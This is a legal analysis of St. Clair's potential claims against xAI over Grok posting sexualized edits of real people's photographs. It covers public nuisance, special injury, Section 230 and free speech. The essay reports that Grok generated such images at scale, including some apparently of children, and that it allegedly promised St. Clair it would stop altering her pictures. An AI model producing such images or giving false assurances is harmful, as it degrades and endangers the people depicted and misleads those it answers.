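New York courts later applied the doctrine to a dam whose spray iced over a public bridge, a racetrack so loud that neighbours could not talk in their homes, and a rock festival likely to overwhelm local roads and medical services. Justice Marlow (2003) collected these examples in *People v. Sturm, Ruger & Co*. Each nuisance came from a particular place that someone was running at the time.

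Products are harder to fit into the doctrine because the manufacturer has usually sold them long before they hurt anyone. Courts have split over lead paint for this reason. In 2008 Rhode Island's Supreme Court overturned a verdict against three paint companies. It held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is not a public right, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that the community has a collective interest in housing that does not poison children. It required three companies that had promoted lead paint despite knowing the danger to pay to make pre-1951 homes safe.

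Lawyers have since tried to apply the doctrine to many other industries. *On Being a Nuisance* (2024), by the law professor John Goldberg (not St. Clair's lawyer), places it at the centre of efforts to hold manufacturers, energy companies and internet platforms liable.

### New York's elements

Copart prepared new cars for dealers on a site in the former Brooklyn Navy Yard. It went out of business after about nine months and sued Consolidated Edison for $1.3 million, blaming emissions from the company's power plant next door for pitted and discoloured paint. The jury found for Consolidated Edison, and the New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

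Cooke's opinion defined both private nuisance, which protects the use of land, and public nuisance. Chief Judge Kaye (2001), in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc*, restated the public version. Under these decisions, St. Clair would have to prove that:

1. xAI's conduct, or its failure to act, created or contributed to the problem.
2. The problem substantially interfered with a right common to the public.
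3. It offended public morals, interfered with the public's use of a public place, or endangered the property, health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people.
4. She suffered a special injury.

St. Clair would also have to prove some kind of fault because, as Cooke explained, "nuisance" describes the consequences of conduct, not a type of conduct. If she says the nuisance came from carelessness, she must prove negligence, which again raises doubts about whether xAI owed her a duty.

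Alternatively, St. Clair could argue that xAI acted intentionally. Under the definition Cooke applied to private nuisance, a company acts intentionally if it knows that its conduct is causing the interference or is substantially certain to cause it. It would be enough for her to show that executives knew Grok was sexualizing photographs of people who had not agreed to it, even if no one at xAI was thinking about her. The publicity in early January would make that knowledge hard to deny. The interference must also be unreasonable, which again means weighing the harm against the usefulness of xAI's conduct.

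### The gun cases

*Sturm, Ruger* is the biggest obstacle to St. Clair's nuisance claim among New York's product cases. Eliot Spitzer, then the state's attorney general, sued handgun manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers. He alleged that they learned from government requests to trace crime guns which models and shops supplied criminals, and that they kept selling in the same way. He asked the court to order them to end the nuisance.

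Marlow's court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2003. He reasoned that the companies sold lawful products without defects in a heavily regulated market, and that the harm was too remote from those sales and directly caused by criminals the companies had no control over. He also warned that a ruling for the state would invite similar suits against every kind of business, and that judges could not sensibly decide which guns a company should sell to which shops. Justice Rosenberger dissented, arguing that the majority had let unfounded fears about future lawsuits override the rule that a court must accept a complaint's allegations at this stage.

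But Marlow accepted that nuisance law can apply to a business whose customers misbehave. He distinguished an earlier ruling against a Rochester nightclub whose customers fought and fired guns in and around the premises. The violence was close to the club in place and time, and it was connected to the club's business of serving alcohol.

Ten years later, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, allowed a nuisance claim in *Williams v Beemiller*, the case about handguns that suppliers had allegedly sold to a trafficking ring. The alleged sales broke federal and state law and endangered a considerable number of people. Daniel Williams had a special injury because someone shot him with one of the guns. The decision is St. Clair's best New York precedent because Williams was a private plaintiff and his claim concerned a product that someone else misused. It also gives her a reason to show that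 Grok's images were illegal, not just offensive.

### Two opioid cases in 2021

Two cases about opioid painkillers ended differently within two months of each other. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It gave three reasons for not applying nuisance law to the marketing of lawful products: selling a product rarely violates a public right, the manufacturer does not control the product after selling it, and a company could remain liable for a product decades after selling it.

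On 30 December a jury on Long Island found that Teva, another drug company, had contributed to a public nuisance in New York. The state and two counties had sued over the marketing and supply of opioids. Teva agreed to settle the following year, before a second trial to decide how much it owed.

The New York verdict shows that a nuisance claim over a product can survive after *Sturm, Ruger*, but a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs were also governments, which do not have to show a special injury. The Oklahoma ruling was based on that state's nuisance statute and does not bind a New York court, though xAI can cite its reasoning. xAI would have difficulty using the point about control, because it still runs Grok.

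### New Mexico's ruling against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta, and in August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid of Santa Fe ruled that the company's Facebook and Instagram platforms had contributed to a public nuisance. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the theory of liability as the first of its kind.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a crisis in young people's mental health and Meta's part in it. The state's adolescent suicide rate was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. A psychiatrist testified that children were sleeping in emergency-room hallways while waiting for a psychiatric bed. Meta's internal documents linked its design to the danger from "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. One from 2019 reported that teenagers made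 up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to groomers. The court also found that the harm extended to sexualized exchanges with Meta's chatbots.

Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the harm to pollution. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Meta had brought up factories first, to try to limit what the court could order. Biedscheid held Meta liable even though other platforms and other causes had contributed to the crisis. He ordered the company to put $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and education. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and barred romantic or sexual conversations between them and Meta's chatbots. Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

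St. Clair could cite the ruling to counter an argument that people who wanted to harass her had other undressing tools. She could also use the comparison with pollution, which fits Grok at least as well as Instagram, since Grok allegedly made the harmful material itself. But New Mexico sued on behalf of its own public, under its own law, and had weeks of testimony about overcrowded hospitals and struggling schools. St. Clair would need evidence that Grok's images had burdened people other than those they depicted.

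### Which public right

New York's definition of public nuisance gives St. Clair three ways to describe the right at stake. The oldest is public decency. The definition still covers conduct that offends public morals, and anyone could read the threads in which Grok posted. But the pornography that X allows consenting adults to post would also violate a right to decency, while St. Clair objects to images made without consent.

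She could instead claim a right to use a public forum without being sexualized. The US Supreme Court called social media "the modern public square" in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), and a woman who leaves X because strangers keep digitally undressing her has lost access to a place where people discuss public affairs. However, *Packingham* was about a state law that kept sex offenders off social networks, and it did not make a company's website public property. Unlike a public highway, X has a private owner who decides who may have an account.

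Safety is the part of the public nuisance definition that best fits St. Clair's claim. Anyone whose photograph was on X in early January could become a target, including people who had never used Grok. This resembles the danger in *Williams*, where trafficked guns threatened the whole community although only some people were shot. A sexualized picture is less dangerous than a handgun, but the definition also covers health and comfort. St. Clair says she lives in fear of the people who look at the images.

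### Harm to many people and harm to the public

xAI can reply that every person has an individual right not to be sexualized, and that violating this right many times does not make it a public one. The second Restatement of Torts supports this argument. It distinguishes a public right from the right each person has not to be assaulted, defamed or negligently injured. Its example is a polluted stream. If the pollution only stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their land, it is not a public nuisance for that reason alone. If it closes a public beach or kills fish that anyone could have caught, it is.

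New York courts still distinguish private nuisance from public nuisance. In December 2025, Voutsinas (2025) ruled on a proposed class action for negligence and private nuisance in *Dudley v API Indus., Inc*. According to an extract in the New York Appellate Digest, private nuisance plaintiffs suffer harm in their private capacity, not as members of the public. St. Clair cannot rely on private nuisance instead, because it protects only the use of land.

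She needs to show a public harm like the closed beach. One possibility is the danger itself, which everyone with a photograph online faced before any user chose a victim. Another is the effect on people whom Grok never depicted. If women took down their pictures or stopped posting because of what they saw happening to others, the public lost something it had enjoyed in common. A survey or an expert in online harassment could provide evidence of this. The California lead-paint ruling would also help her, because that court found a public right in the safety of private homes.

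### How many images Grok made

Several groups tried to measure the surge. Copyleaks, an analysis company, looked through the public photo feed on Grok's account in late December. Reuters reporters read the requests users sent to Grok during a ten-minute period on 2 January. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a day of Grok's posts from 5 to 6 January. AI Forensics, *The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each analysed larger collections of images.

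| Source | Sample and method | Result | Rate per minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Brief review of Grok's public photo feed, late December | About one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute | 1 | Small sample; consent judged from outside |
| Reuters | 102 public requests to put people in bikinis, ten minutes on 2 January | Grok fully complied at least 21 times | 2 | Very short period; one type of request |
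| AI Forensics | About 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January, sorted by software | 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing | Not estimated | Gives a share, not a total; consent unknown |
| Oh | Images Grok's account posted in 24 hours | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour | 112 | One day near the height of the surge; broad category |
| *The New York Times* | Estimate from 4.4 million images posted over nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women | 139 | Leaves out men; consent unknown |
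| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January, sorted by software | About 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children | 190 | Counts swimwear; did not examine the requests or original photographs |

The highest rate is 190 times the lowest, but the studies measured different things. Before the surge peaked, Copyleaks looked for images of people who had not consented. The Center counted any realistic image of a person in a sexual pose or revealing clothing, which would include images of invented people and a swimwear model's edit of her own photograph.

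The Center found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample of 20,000. A random sample of that size should be accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The definition of "sexualized" and the software's mistakes affect the overall total more than chance does. The Center's figure for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could move that estimate up or down by about a fifth.

In New York, a public nuisance must endanger or injure "a considerable number of persons". Even the lowest estimate of the number of images is substantial. If Copyleaks' rate had held for the 11 days the Center studied, Grok would have posted about 15,800 nonconsensual images. But nobody has published a count of the people in them, and some people were targeted repeatedly, as St. Clair says she was. xAI's records could show how many people were pictured.

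Oh also found that the five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour over a similar period. Grok's rate was about 85 times as high, although her category for Grok also included suggestive pictures. These figures would make it hard for xAI to argue that its contribution was trivial or that the same images would have appeared anyway.

### Whether xAI controlled the source

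xAI kept control of Grok, unlike the manufacturers of lead paint, handguns and painkillers, which had sold their products and could not get them back. Users chose the photographs and wrote the requests, but the customers of the Rochester nightclub also chose to fight. Grok's images appeared even closer to the business than that violence did, because they were in the company's own replies.

The effect of the paywall suggests that xAI could raise or lower the number of images produced. Oh's rate for 5 and 6 January was about 6,700 images an hour, and the estimate in the South Carolina woman's complaint for 9 January, the day after the paywall, was about 1,500. If the two counts used similar methods, the output fell by more than three-quarters. Users losing interest could explain some of the fall, and the rules on later repairs may limit what a jury hears about it.

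xAI's control did not extend to copies that people saved and posted elsewhere. Nuisance law does not always let a company escape responsibility on this ground. Marlow cited a New York case in which a developer remained liable for inadequate sewage systems after selling the properties, and another that went ahead against a chemical company although it had hired someone else to dispose of its waste. St. Clair can use both cases for images that spread beyond Grok's account. The images still on that account are a simpler matter, because xAI could delete them.

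In *Sturm, Ruger*, Marlow quoted a federal court's view that even defective products belong under product law. xAI could therefore argue that if Grok is a product, the design claim is the proper one, even though Marlow also relied partly on the fact that handguns had no defect and St. Clair says Grok did have one. St. Clair could plead nuisance as an alternative, based on xAI's operation of the Grok account, because running an account that posts harmful pictures every minute looks more like running a power plant than selling a product.

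### Whether her injury is special

St. Clair's hardest task is to show that she suffered a different kind of harm than the public did. In *532 Madison*, part of a Manhattan office tower's wall collapsed in 1997, and the city closed the surrounding streets. Businesses there sued over lost income, as did others after a construction accident near Times Square. The Court of Appeals required harm "different in kind, not merely in degree", and held that they had no special injury because every business and resident in the area faced similar losses. The court wanted to avoid the huge number of lawsuits that would follow if everyone affected by a public problem could sue.

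St. Clair's public nuisance claim depends heavily on whom the court compares her with. In *Davies v S.A. Dunn & Co., LLC* (Lynch, 2021), residents who lived within 1.5 miles of a landfill claimed that its smell had ruined their enjoyment of their homes. They compared themselves with everyone who encountered the smell, including commuters and schoolchildren. The court compared them only with the other homeowners and renters nearby, who had suffered in the same way, and dismissed the claim. Justice Aarons dissented, reasoning that damage to a person's home is different from smelling something unpleasant in the street.

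xAI will want to compare St. Clair with the other people Grok sexualized. On that comparison, her humiliation and fear are much like theirs, and having more images made of her is a difference in degree. The scale estimates then work against her. They help prove that Grok harmed the public, but the Court of Appeals has said that an injury stops being special when it is so widespread that it affects a whole community.

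St. Clair will want to compare herself with everyone who had a photograph on X, most of whom only risked the harm she suffered. The court in *Williams* seems to have reasoned this way, since it did not ask whether other people had been shot with trafficked guns. *Booth v. Hanson Aggregates*, which Lynch cited, also helps her. A quarry's operations had dried up some residents' wells, and the court found a special injury, even though those residents shared it, because other property owners in the community had a public water supply. Grok's victims are likewise a group whose injury the rest of the public does not share.

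St. Clair's comparison to Fitzherbert's rider is the more natural one. The plaintiffs in *Davies* and *532 Madison* had suffered the public problem itself, the smell or the closed street, like everyone around them. The rider fell into the ditch, and he would still have had a claim if three other people had fallen in that night. But New York courts have usually found this kind of distinct harm in physical injury, damaged property or a lost livelihood, and St. Clair's main injury is emotional distress.

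Some of her other allegations are more individual:

- **Lost income.** In *Leo v. General Electric*, commercial fishers could sue over pollution of the Hudson River because they had lost their livelihoods, unlike people who fished for pleasure. St. Clair says she lost the money she earned from her X account. The fishers' losses came from the pollution, though, while hers came from X's decision to remove her subscription. She would have to show that the removal was part of the same wrong.
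- **Grok's assurance.** Grok allegedly told her that it would not alter her pictures again. Few other victims may have received such a reply, but it is better evidence of fault than of a different injury.
- **The images themselves.** Swastikas on a Jewish woman's swimwear and a picture made from a photograph of her at 14 are especially cruel. Other victims have reported images of themselves as children, so a court could treat these facts as making a shared injury worse.

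Private plaintiffs have lost on this element even after proving nearly everything else. The NAACP sued gun companies in a New York federal court in 1999. Judge Jack Weinstein found in 2003 that the companies had contributed to a public nuisance, but he dismissed the case because the NAACP's members had suffered a greater amount of gun violence than other New Yorkers, not a different kind of harm. St. Clair is in a better position than an organization suing for its members because her claim concerns particular pictures of her.

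A federal judge has some freedom in choosing which comparison to use. Lynch acknowledged that several federal courts, including some in New York, had used the wider one in landfill and pollution cases, but he rejected their approach because he thought the Court of Appeals had chosen the narrower one. Judge Carter would have to decide whether Lynch read that court correctly, and whether a rule about smells and closed streets makes sense for pictures of identifiable people.

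### Regulating an industry by lawsuit

Many judges dislike public nuisance claims against companies because the doctrine has few natural limits. Marlow thought anyone with a creative mind could connect a social problem to the way a business makes or sells its products. The federal court he quoted feared that nuisance law would "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". If xAI is liable for sexualized images, someone could bring a similar claim against the maker of a photo editor or a phone camera. Developers might respond by refusing harmless requests, and the public would have no say in where the limits fell.

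Private suits make the problem of accountability worse. FindLaw quotes Weinstein's remark that a private person who sues over a public nuisance acts as "a de facto private attorney general". Voters can remove an attorney general, but they have no control over St. Clair or her lawyers.

The New Mexico case partly supports this objection. Biedscheid decided how many hours a month teenagers may use Instagram, which looks like a decision for a legislature. Before he ruled, Meta warned that it might withdraw from the state if it had to follow impractical orders, according to DRG News (2026). But he also recognized limits on what a court should do. He did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll because Meta's competitors use them too, and restricting only Meta would have put it at a disadvantage. He wrote that his decision "does not seek to close or demolish Meta's platforms", as MLex's *Meta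 ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies* (2026) reports.

Courts can also award money without shutting a business down. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a cement plant covered its neighbours' land with dust. Closing it would have put 300 people out of work and wasted a $45 million investment, while the neighbours' permanent damages came to $185,000. The Court of Appeals let the plant keep running if it paid those damages. A judge could similarly make xAI compensate St. Clair for the images without restricting the rest of Grok.

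St. Clair also asks less of a judge than Spitzer did. Marlow complained that the state had not identified a practical way for gun companies to end the nuisance. St. Clair can propose that xAI check finished images or block edits of her photographs.

Predictions of endless litigation can be wrong as well. *A Crack in the Floodgates*, Sonner's article on *Williams*, opens with a warning that a win for the plaintiff would bankrupt the gun industry. The industry is still in business, but that is weak evidence against the warning because a federal law protects gun companies from many lawsuits.

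Marlow wanted legislators to decide such questions, and in 2021 New York passed a law that treats some unlawful or unreasonable ways of selling and marketing guns as a public nuisance. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2025. xAI can cite the law to show that legislators know how to extend the doctrine to an industry when they want to. St. Clair can answer that New York's courts were hearing nuisance cases long before the gun law, and that a company that posts the harmful material itself is more like the defendants in those cases than a gun manufacturer is.

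## Section 230 and free speech as defences

xAI has two defences that could defeat most of St. Clair's claims at once, whichever tort they rest on. Section 230 bars claims that blame an online service for information someone else provided. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it has limited private lawsuits as well as official censorship, because a court that makes someone pay for speech is using the power of the state.

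Both defences depend on who made the pictures. Section 230 can protect xAI only if the pictures count as somebody else's information, but a free-speech defence is easier to make if they are xAI's own expression.

### The three-part test

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". It also overrides inconsistent state law, under a clause quoted by Manatt. If Section 230 covers St. Clair's claims, a judge will have to dismiss them even if they are valid under New York tort law.

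The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applies a test with three parts, for example in *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016). A defendant is immune from a claim if:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, a term that covers almost any website or app that many people can connect to.
2. The claim rests on information that another information content provider supplied.
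3. The claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

X is clearly an interactive computer service, and Grok very probably is one too. The publishing requirement is broad, because courts treat decisions to post, edit or remove material as a publisher's work. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a hoaxer posted a man's phone number under advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court held America Online immune even though the man had complained repeatedly. St. Clair's reports to X are some of her best evidence of negligence, but they would not defeat immunity for images that count as someone else's information.

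Most of the argument will therefore be about who supplied the images. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, points out that a company can merely host some material on a site and be the provider of other material there. More than one party can also be responsible for the same image, so xAI cannot establish a Section 230 defence just by showing that a user asked for it.

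The words "in part" must have limits, because otherwise a website would lose its immunity by correcting a spelling mistake. In *LeadClick*, the Second Circuit considered whether the company had helped develop what made the material unlawful, and found that it had because it took part in producing the deceptive content of fake news sites that advertised weight-loss products.

New York's Court of Appeals made a similar distinction in *Shiamili v. Real Estate Group of New York* (2011). The operators of a property website had turned a reader's hostile comment into a separate post, with new headings and a picture of Jesus bearing the plaintiff's face. The court held, by four votes to three, that Section 230 protected them from liability for the comments. It considered the headings and the picture separately, because the operators had added them, and found them not defamatory.

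### Why St. Clair calls the images xAI's creation

Feiner's *Grok undressed the mother of one of Elon Musk’s kids* quotes St. Clair's complaint as saying that Grok's output is "xAI's own creation". This statement is aimed at Section 230's requirement that the content come from "another" provider. If xAI created the pictures even in part, they did not come only from another provider, and St. Clair defeats the Section 230 defence without having to address publishing or design.

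The facts alleged give St. Clair a good argument. The photograph showed her in ordinary clothes and the request was a line of text, so neither was a sexual image. xAI's software generated the appearance of her body, the fabric and the light.

*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals decision from California, gives an example that also helps St. Clair. A website operator may trim a user's message without losing immunity, but an operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting is responsible for the resulting libel. Grok allegedly did much the same by turning an innocent photograph into a degrading one.

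The comparison isn't perfect, because the imaginary editor deletes the word on his own initiative, while Grok was following a user's instruction. The user is therefore responsible too, but that does not obviously make xAI less responsible.

### Following one image through X

One group of companies owns the software, the account and the network, but the group's immunity is stronger at some stages than at others.

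| Step | Who supplied the information | Strength of immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | St. Clair, or whoever posted it | Very strong, but she does not complain about it |
| Request to Grok | The user | Strong for displaying the words |
| Edited picture | The model, working from the photograph and the request | Weak, though disputed |
| Reply containing the picture | xAI's own account, automatically | Weak if xAI helped create the picture, strong if it did not |
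| Hosting and recommending the reply | X, distributing what the Grok account posted | Strong for users' posts, doubtful for Grok's |

The requests themselves could cause distress, because a stranger's public demand to undress someone is humiliating to read. But X only hosted those words, so St. Clair probably cannot recover damages for them. Her lawyers will have to separate that distress from the distress the pictures caused.

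xAI's position on the edited picture may vary from one request to the next. If a user described a pose and a garment in detail, he supplied much of what made the result offensive. If he typed a few vague words, Grok chose the details. The swimwear marked with swastikas is a good example, since it matters whether a user asked for the symbols or Grok added them. Even with a detailed request, though, somebody still had to turn the description into a realistic picture of St. Clair.

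The automated reply is unusual because xAI ran the Grok account that posted it, whereas most Section 230 cases involve a company that hosts posts from accounts it does not control. If the picture was partly xAI's work, posting it was no different from a newspaper printing a picture by its own staff. A court that attributed the picture entirely to the user would probably see the reply as ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects whether a person or a program does it.

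X might claim immunity for hosting the reply by arguing that Grok is "another" provider, since separate companies in the group ran the network and the chatbot. But St. Clair sued the parent company, and a judge may not accept that two parts of one business are separate providers. To defend its recommendations, X could rely on *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected algorithms that allegedly suggested Hamas material to users. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) explains that this protection depended on Facebook not having created the material.

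Reposted copies are harder to classify. Someone who saves a picture and posts it again has chosen to publish it, so X looks more like an ordinary host, but the picture still came partly from Grok.

### Tool or author

The lawyer Jess Miers argued in a 2023 Techdirt article that Section 230 should protect generative AI because its output depends on what users ask for and on material that other people wrote. On this view, a model is a neutral tool like a search engine.

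xAI could support this view with *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019). Dishonest locksmiths had given search engines false locations, which the companies' software turned into pins on a map. A federal appeals court in Washington held the companies immune because the pins merely presented the locksmiths' information in another form. A court could describe Grok as turning a user's words into a picture by a similar automatic process.

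But a map pin contains no more information than the address behind it, whereas a written request for swimwear does not specify the body shape or facial expression that makes a fake convincing. Villanueva also discusses *Roommates.com*, in which the site kept its immunity for a blank "Additional Comments" box because it displayed what users wrote without telling them what to write. Grok's request box is just as open, but Grok's output differs from what the user entered.

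Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's false statements because the program composes them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing that year, though remarks at a hearing have no legal force. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) calls the AI "the author and creator" of such content. An article in the Daily Journal anticipates the counterargument that chatbots only "remix" their training data, but rejects it because people value generative AI for producing something new.

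The case for treating xAI as an author is stronger, mainly because the statute covers people who are only partly responsible and does not require intent. "Author" may even be misleading, since a company can help create a picture that none of its employees imagined.

The neutral-tool argument would be stronger for an image editor that only provides brushes and layers. xAI's advertising also weakens the argument, because the *Roommates.com* court protected tools whose owner did not encourage unlawful use, and a jury may hear a good deal of evidence about how xAI promoted "spicy" mode.

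### Court rulings on AI output

When the images of St. Clair spread in January 2026, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reported that US courts had yet to decide whether a generative model creates its output or merely hosts it. Baldocchi assumes that Section 230 protects platforms offering generative AI, but cites a news article and the statute, not a court ruling.

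The closest decision so far came on 24 March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. People who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to promote an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

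St. Clair's argument is very similar, and her facts are arguably stronger, because Grok started from a harmless photograph, whereas Meta's tool embellished a fraudulent message that the scammers had written.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a nearly identical case whose plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers had made the false statements themselves. The two rulings suggest that St. Clair should concentrate on how Grok made the images and say less about how X promoted them.

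*Bouck* could also help St. Clair with negligence. Meta argued that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no person had known they were suspicious. Seeborg found this argument "confounding", because Meta had chosen to rely on software. If a program rejected St. Clair's reports, her lawyers can cite his reasoning. Goldman thinks Seeborg dealt too quickly with the difficult question of when a company knows what its machines have processed.

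The ruling has limits as a precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that Seeborg assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and made no findings of fact. He also dismissed the case in June because the plaintiffs, by arguing that Meta had made the false statements, had turned their suit into a securities fraud claim, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Another judge of the same court followed him in July in two related cases. Neither judge's rulings bind a court in New York.

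Crowell & Moring also cite *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a California federal judge held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. A user is still the author of a post that AI removes, so the decision gives xAI little support here.

In April 2025, X challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes under both Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). That challenge concerned material that users post, where Section 230 protection is strongest. In the California class action over Grok's images, the motions described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) seek a transfer to Texas and a pause in the case, but do not address whether immunity applies.

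xAI may also find it hard to end a case early on this ground. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute at the dismissal stage. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Meta could not immediately appeal a refusal to apply Section 230. Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote the opinion.

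Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes the Ninth Circuit's decision. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) objects that even services with a good defence will have to pay for long lawsuits. Judge Carter does not have to follow the decision, but if New York's federal courts took the same view, St. Clair could obtain xAI's records before any appeals court considered immunity.

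### Suing over the design

Even if a court decides that the pictures were information provided by users, St. Clair can argue that a claim about a product's design does not treat xAI as a publisher. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, made that argument unsuccessfully in *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019).

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used Grindr, a dating app, to impersonate him. More than a thousand men came to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex, and Grindr allegedly ignored about a hundred complaints. Goldberg argued that the app was defective because it could not adequately detect or block abusive users. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the design claims. It reasoned that the missing safeguards mattered only because they would have made it harder for the boyfriend to post false profiles, so the claims were really about what he had posted.

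xAI can make the same point about an image checker, whose purpose is to keep particular pictures off X. *Herrick* is also a summary order, a type of ruling that does not bind later courts, though a Manhattan judge will take it seriously. The important difference is that Grindr did not write the false profiles. If it had offered a feature that invented them on request and posted them from its own account, Herrick's case would have looked much more like St. Clair's.

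The argument succeeded two years later in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photograph. Their parents said many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100 miles per hour. The federal appeals court in California allowed the negligent-design claim because a manufacturer's duty to make a safe product is separate from publishing, and because Snap had made the filter itself.

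Grok's editing function is likewise xAI's own feature. But the Speed Filter was dangerous even if nobody saw the photograph, and most of St. Clair's distress comes from people seeing the pictures. *Lemmon* therefore fits best with the claim that Grok should not have made the images, and less well with the claim that X should have removed them sooner.

Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. The court left open whether the result would have been different if she had searched for the video.

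If a recommendation of someone else's video is a company's own expression, a picture generated by the company's software is even more clearly so. xAI might rely on the point about searching, because users asked for the images, but St. Clair did not, and neither did most of the people who saw them in a thread. On recommendations, *Force* will carry more weight than *Anderson* in New York because the Second Circuit decided it.

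The worst precedent for St. Clair is the July 2025 ruling in *Patterson v. Meta*, the Buffalo shooting case, which the plaintiffs have appealed to the Court of Appeals. The majority held that the case was about racist material posted by others, despite the plaintiffs' claims about addictive design. The dissenters thought the plaintiffs were suing over features that kept the gunman online regardless of what he watched.

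How much *Patterson* matters depends on which court decides St. Clair's case. Section 230 is federal law, so a federal judge does not have to accept a state court's reading of it. If her case went back to a New York trial court, *Patterson* would bind the judge unless the appeals court for Manhattan or the Court of Appeals had ruled differently. Even if it did bind the judge, St. Clair could point out that the platforms in *Patterson* had not made the racist material.

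The assurance St. Clair received might support a claim that Section 230 does not bar. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles with nude pictures of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed. The federal appeals court in California held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service it had taken on. But it let her pursue a claim based on the promise itself, because breaking a promise is different from publishing. St. Clair's reported counts do not include such a claim, so her lawyers might consider adding one.

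### Whether the images are protected speech

Goldman describes a pattern in which plaintiffs get around Section 230 and then lose because of the argument they used to do it, as in *Bouck*. St. Clair runs a similar risk, because if she persuades a judge that xAI created the pictures, xAI can answer that the First Amendment protects them.

Pictures are speech, and new kinds of media do not receive less protection for being new. The Supreme Court protected violent video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to create exceptions to free-speech protection by weighing the value of a type of speech against its harm to society. A realistic fake of an adult does not automatically lose protection because it is sexual, false or cruel.

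In both cases, however, people had decided what to express. For Grok's images, a court first has to identify a speaker. The user is one possibility, but his request is distinct from the image, and St. Clair is not suing him. xAI could still argue that a large award would make it refuse lawful requests from other users. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it held that a state could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. *Smith* is a criminal case, but it gives xAI a constitutional objection to strict liability, which also requires no proof of knowledge.

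xAI itself is another candidate. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, and JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports its argument that developing a model is an "expressive act". PPC Land (2026) explains that xAI regards its training data, system prompts and guardrails as editorial choices that reflect its values.

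Among other precedents, xAI cites *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The court treated the custom websites as the designer's own speech, even though her words would be combined with the couple's. By that reasoning, a picture that Grok generates at a user's request could be xAI's speech too.

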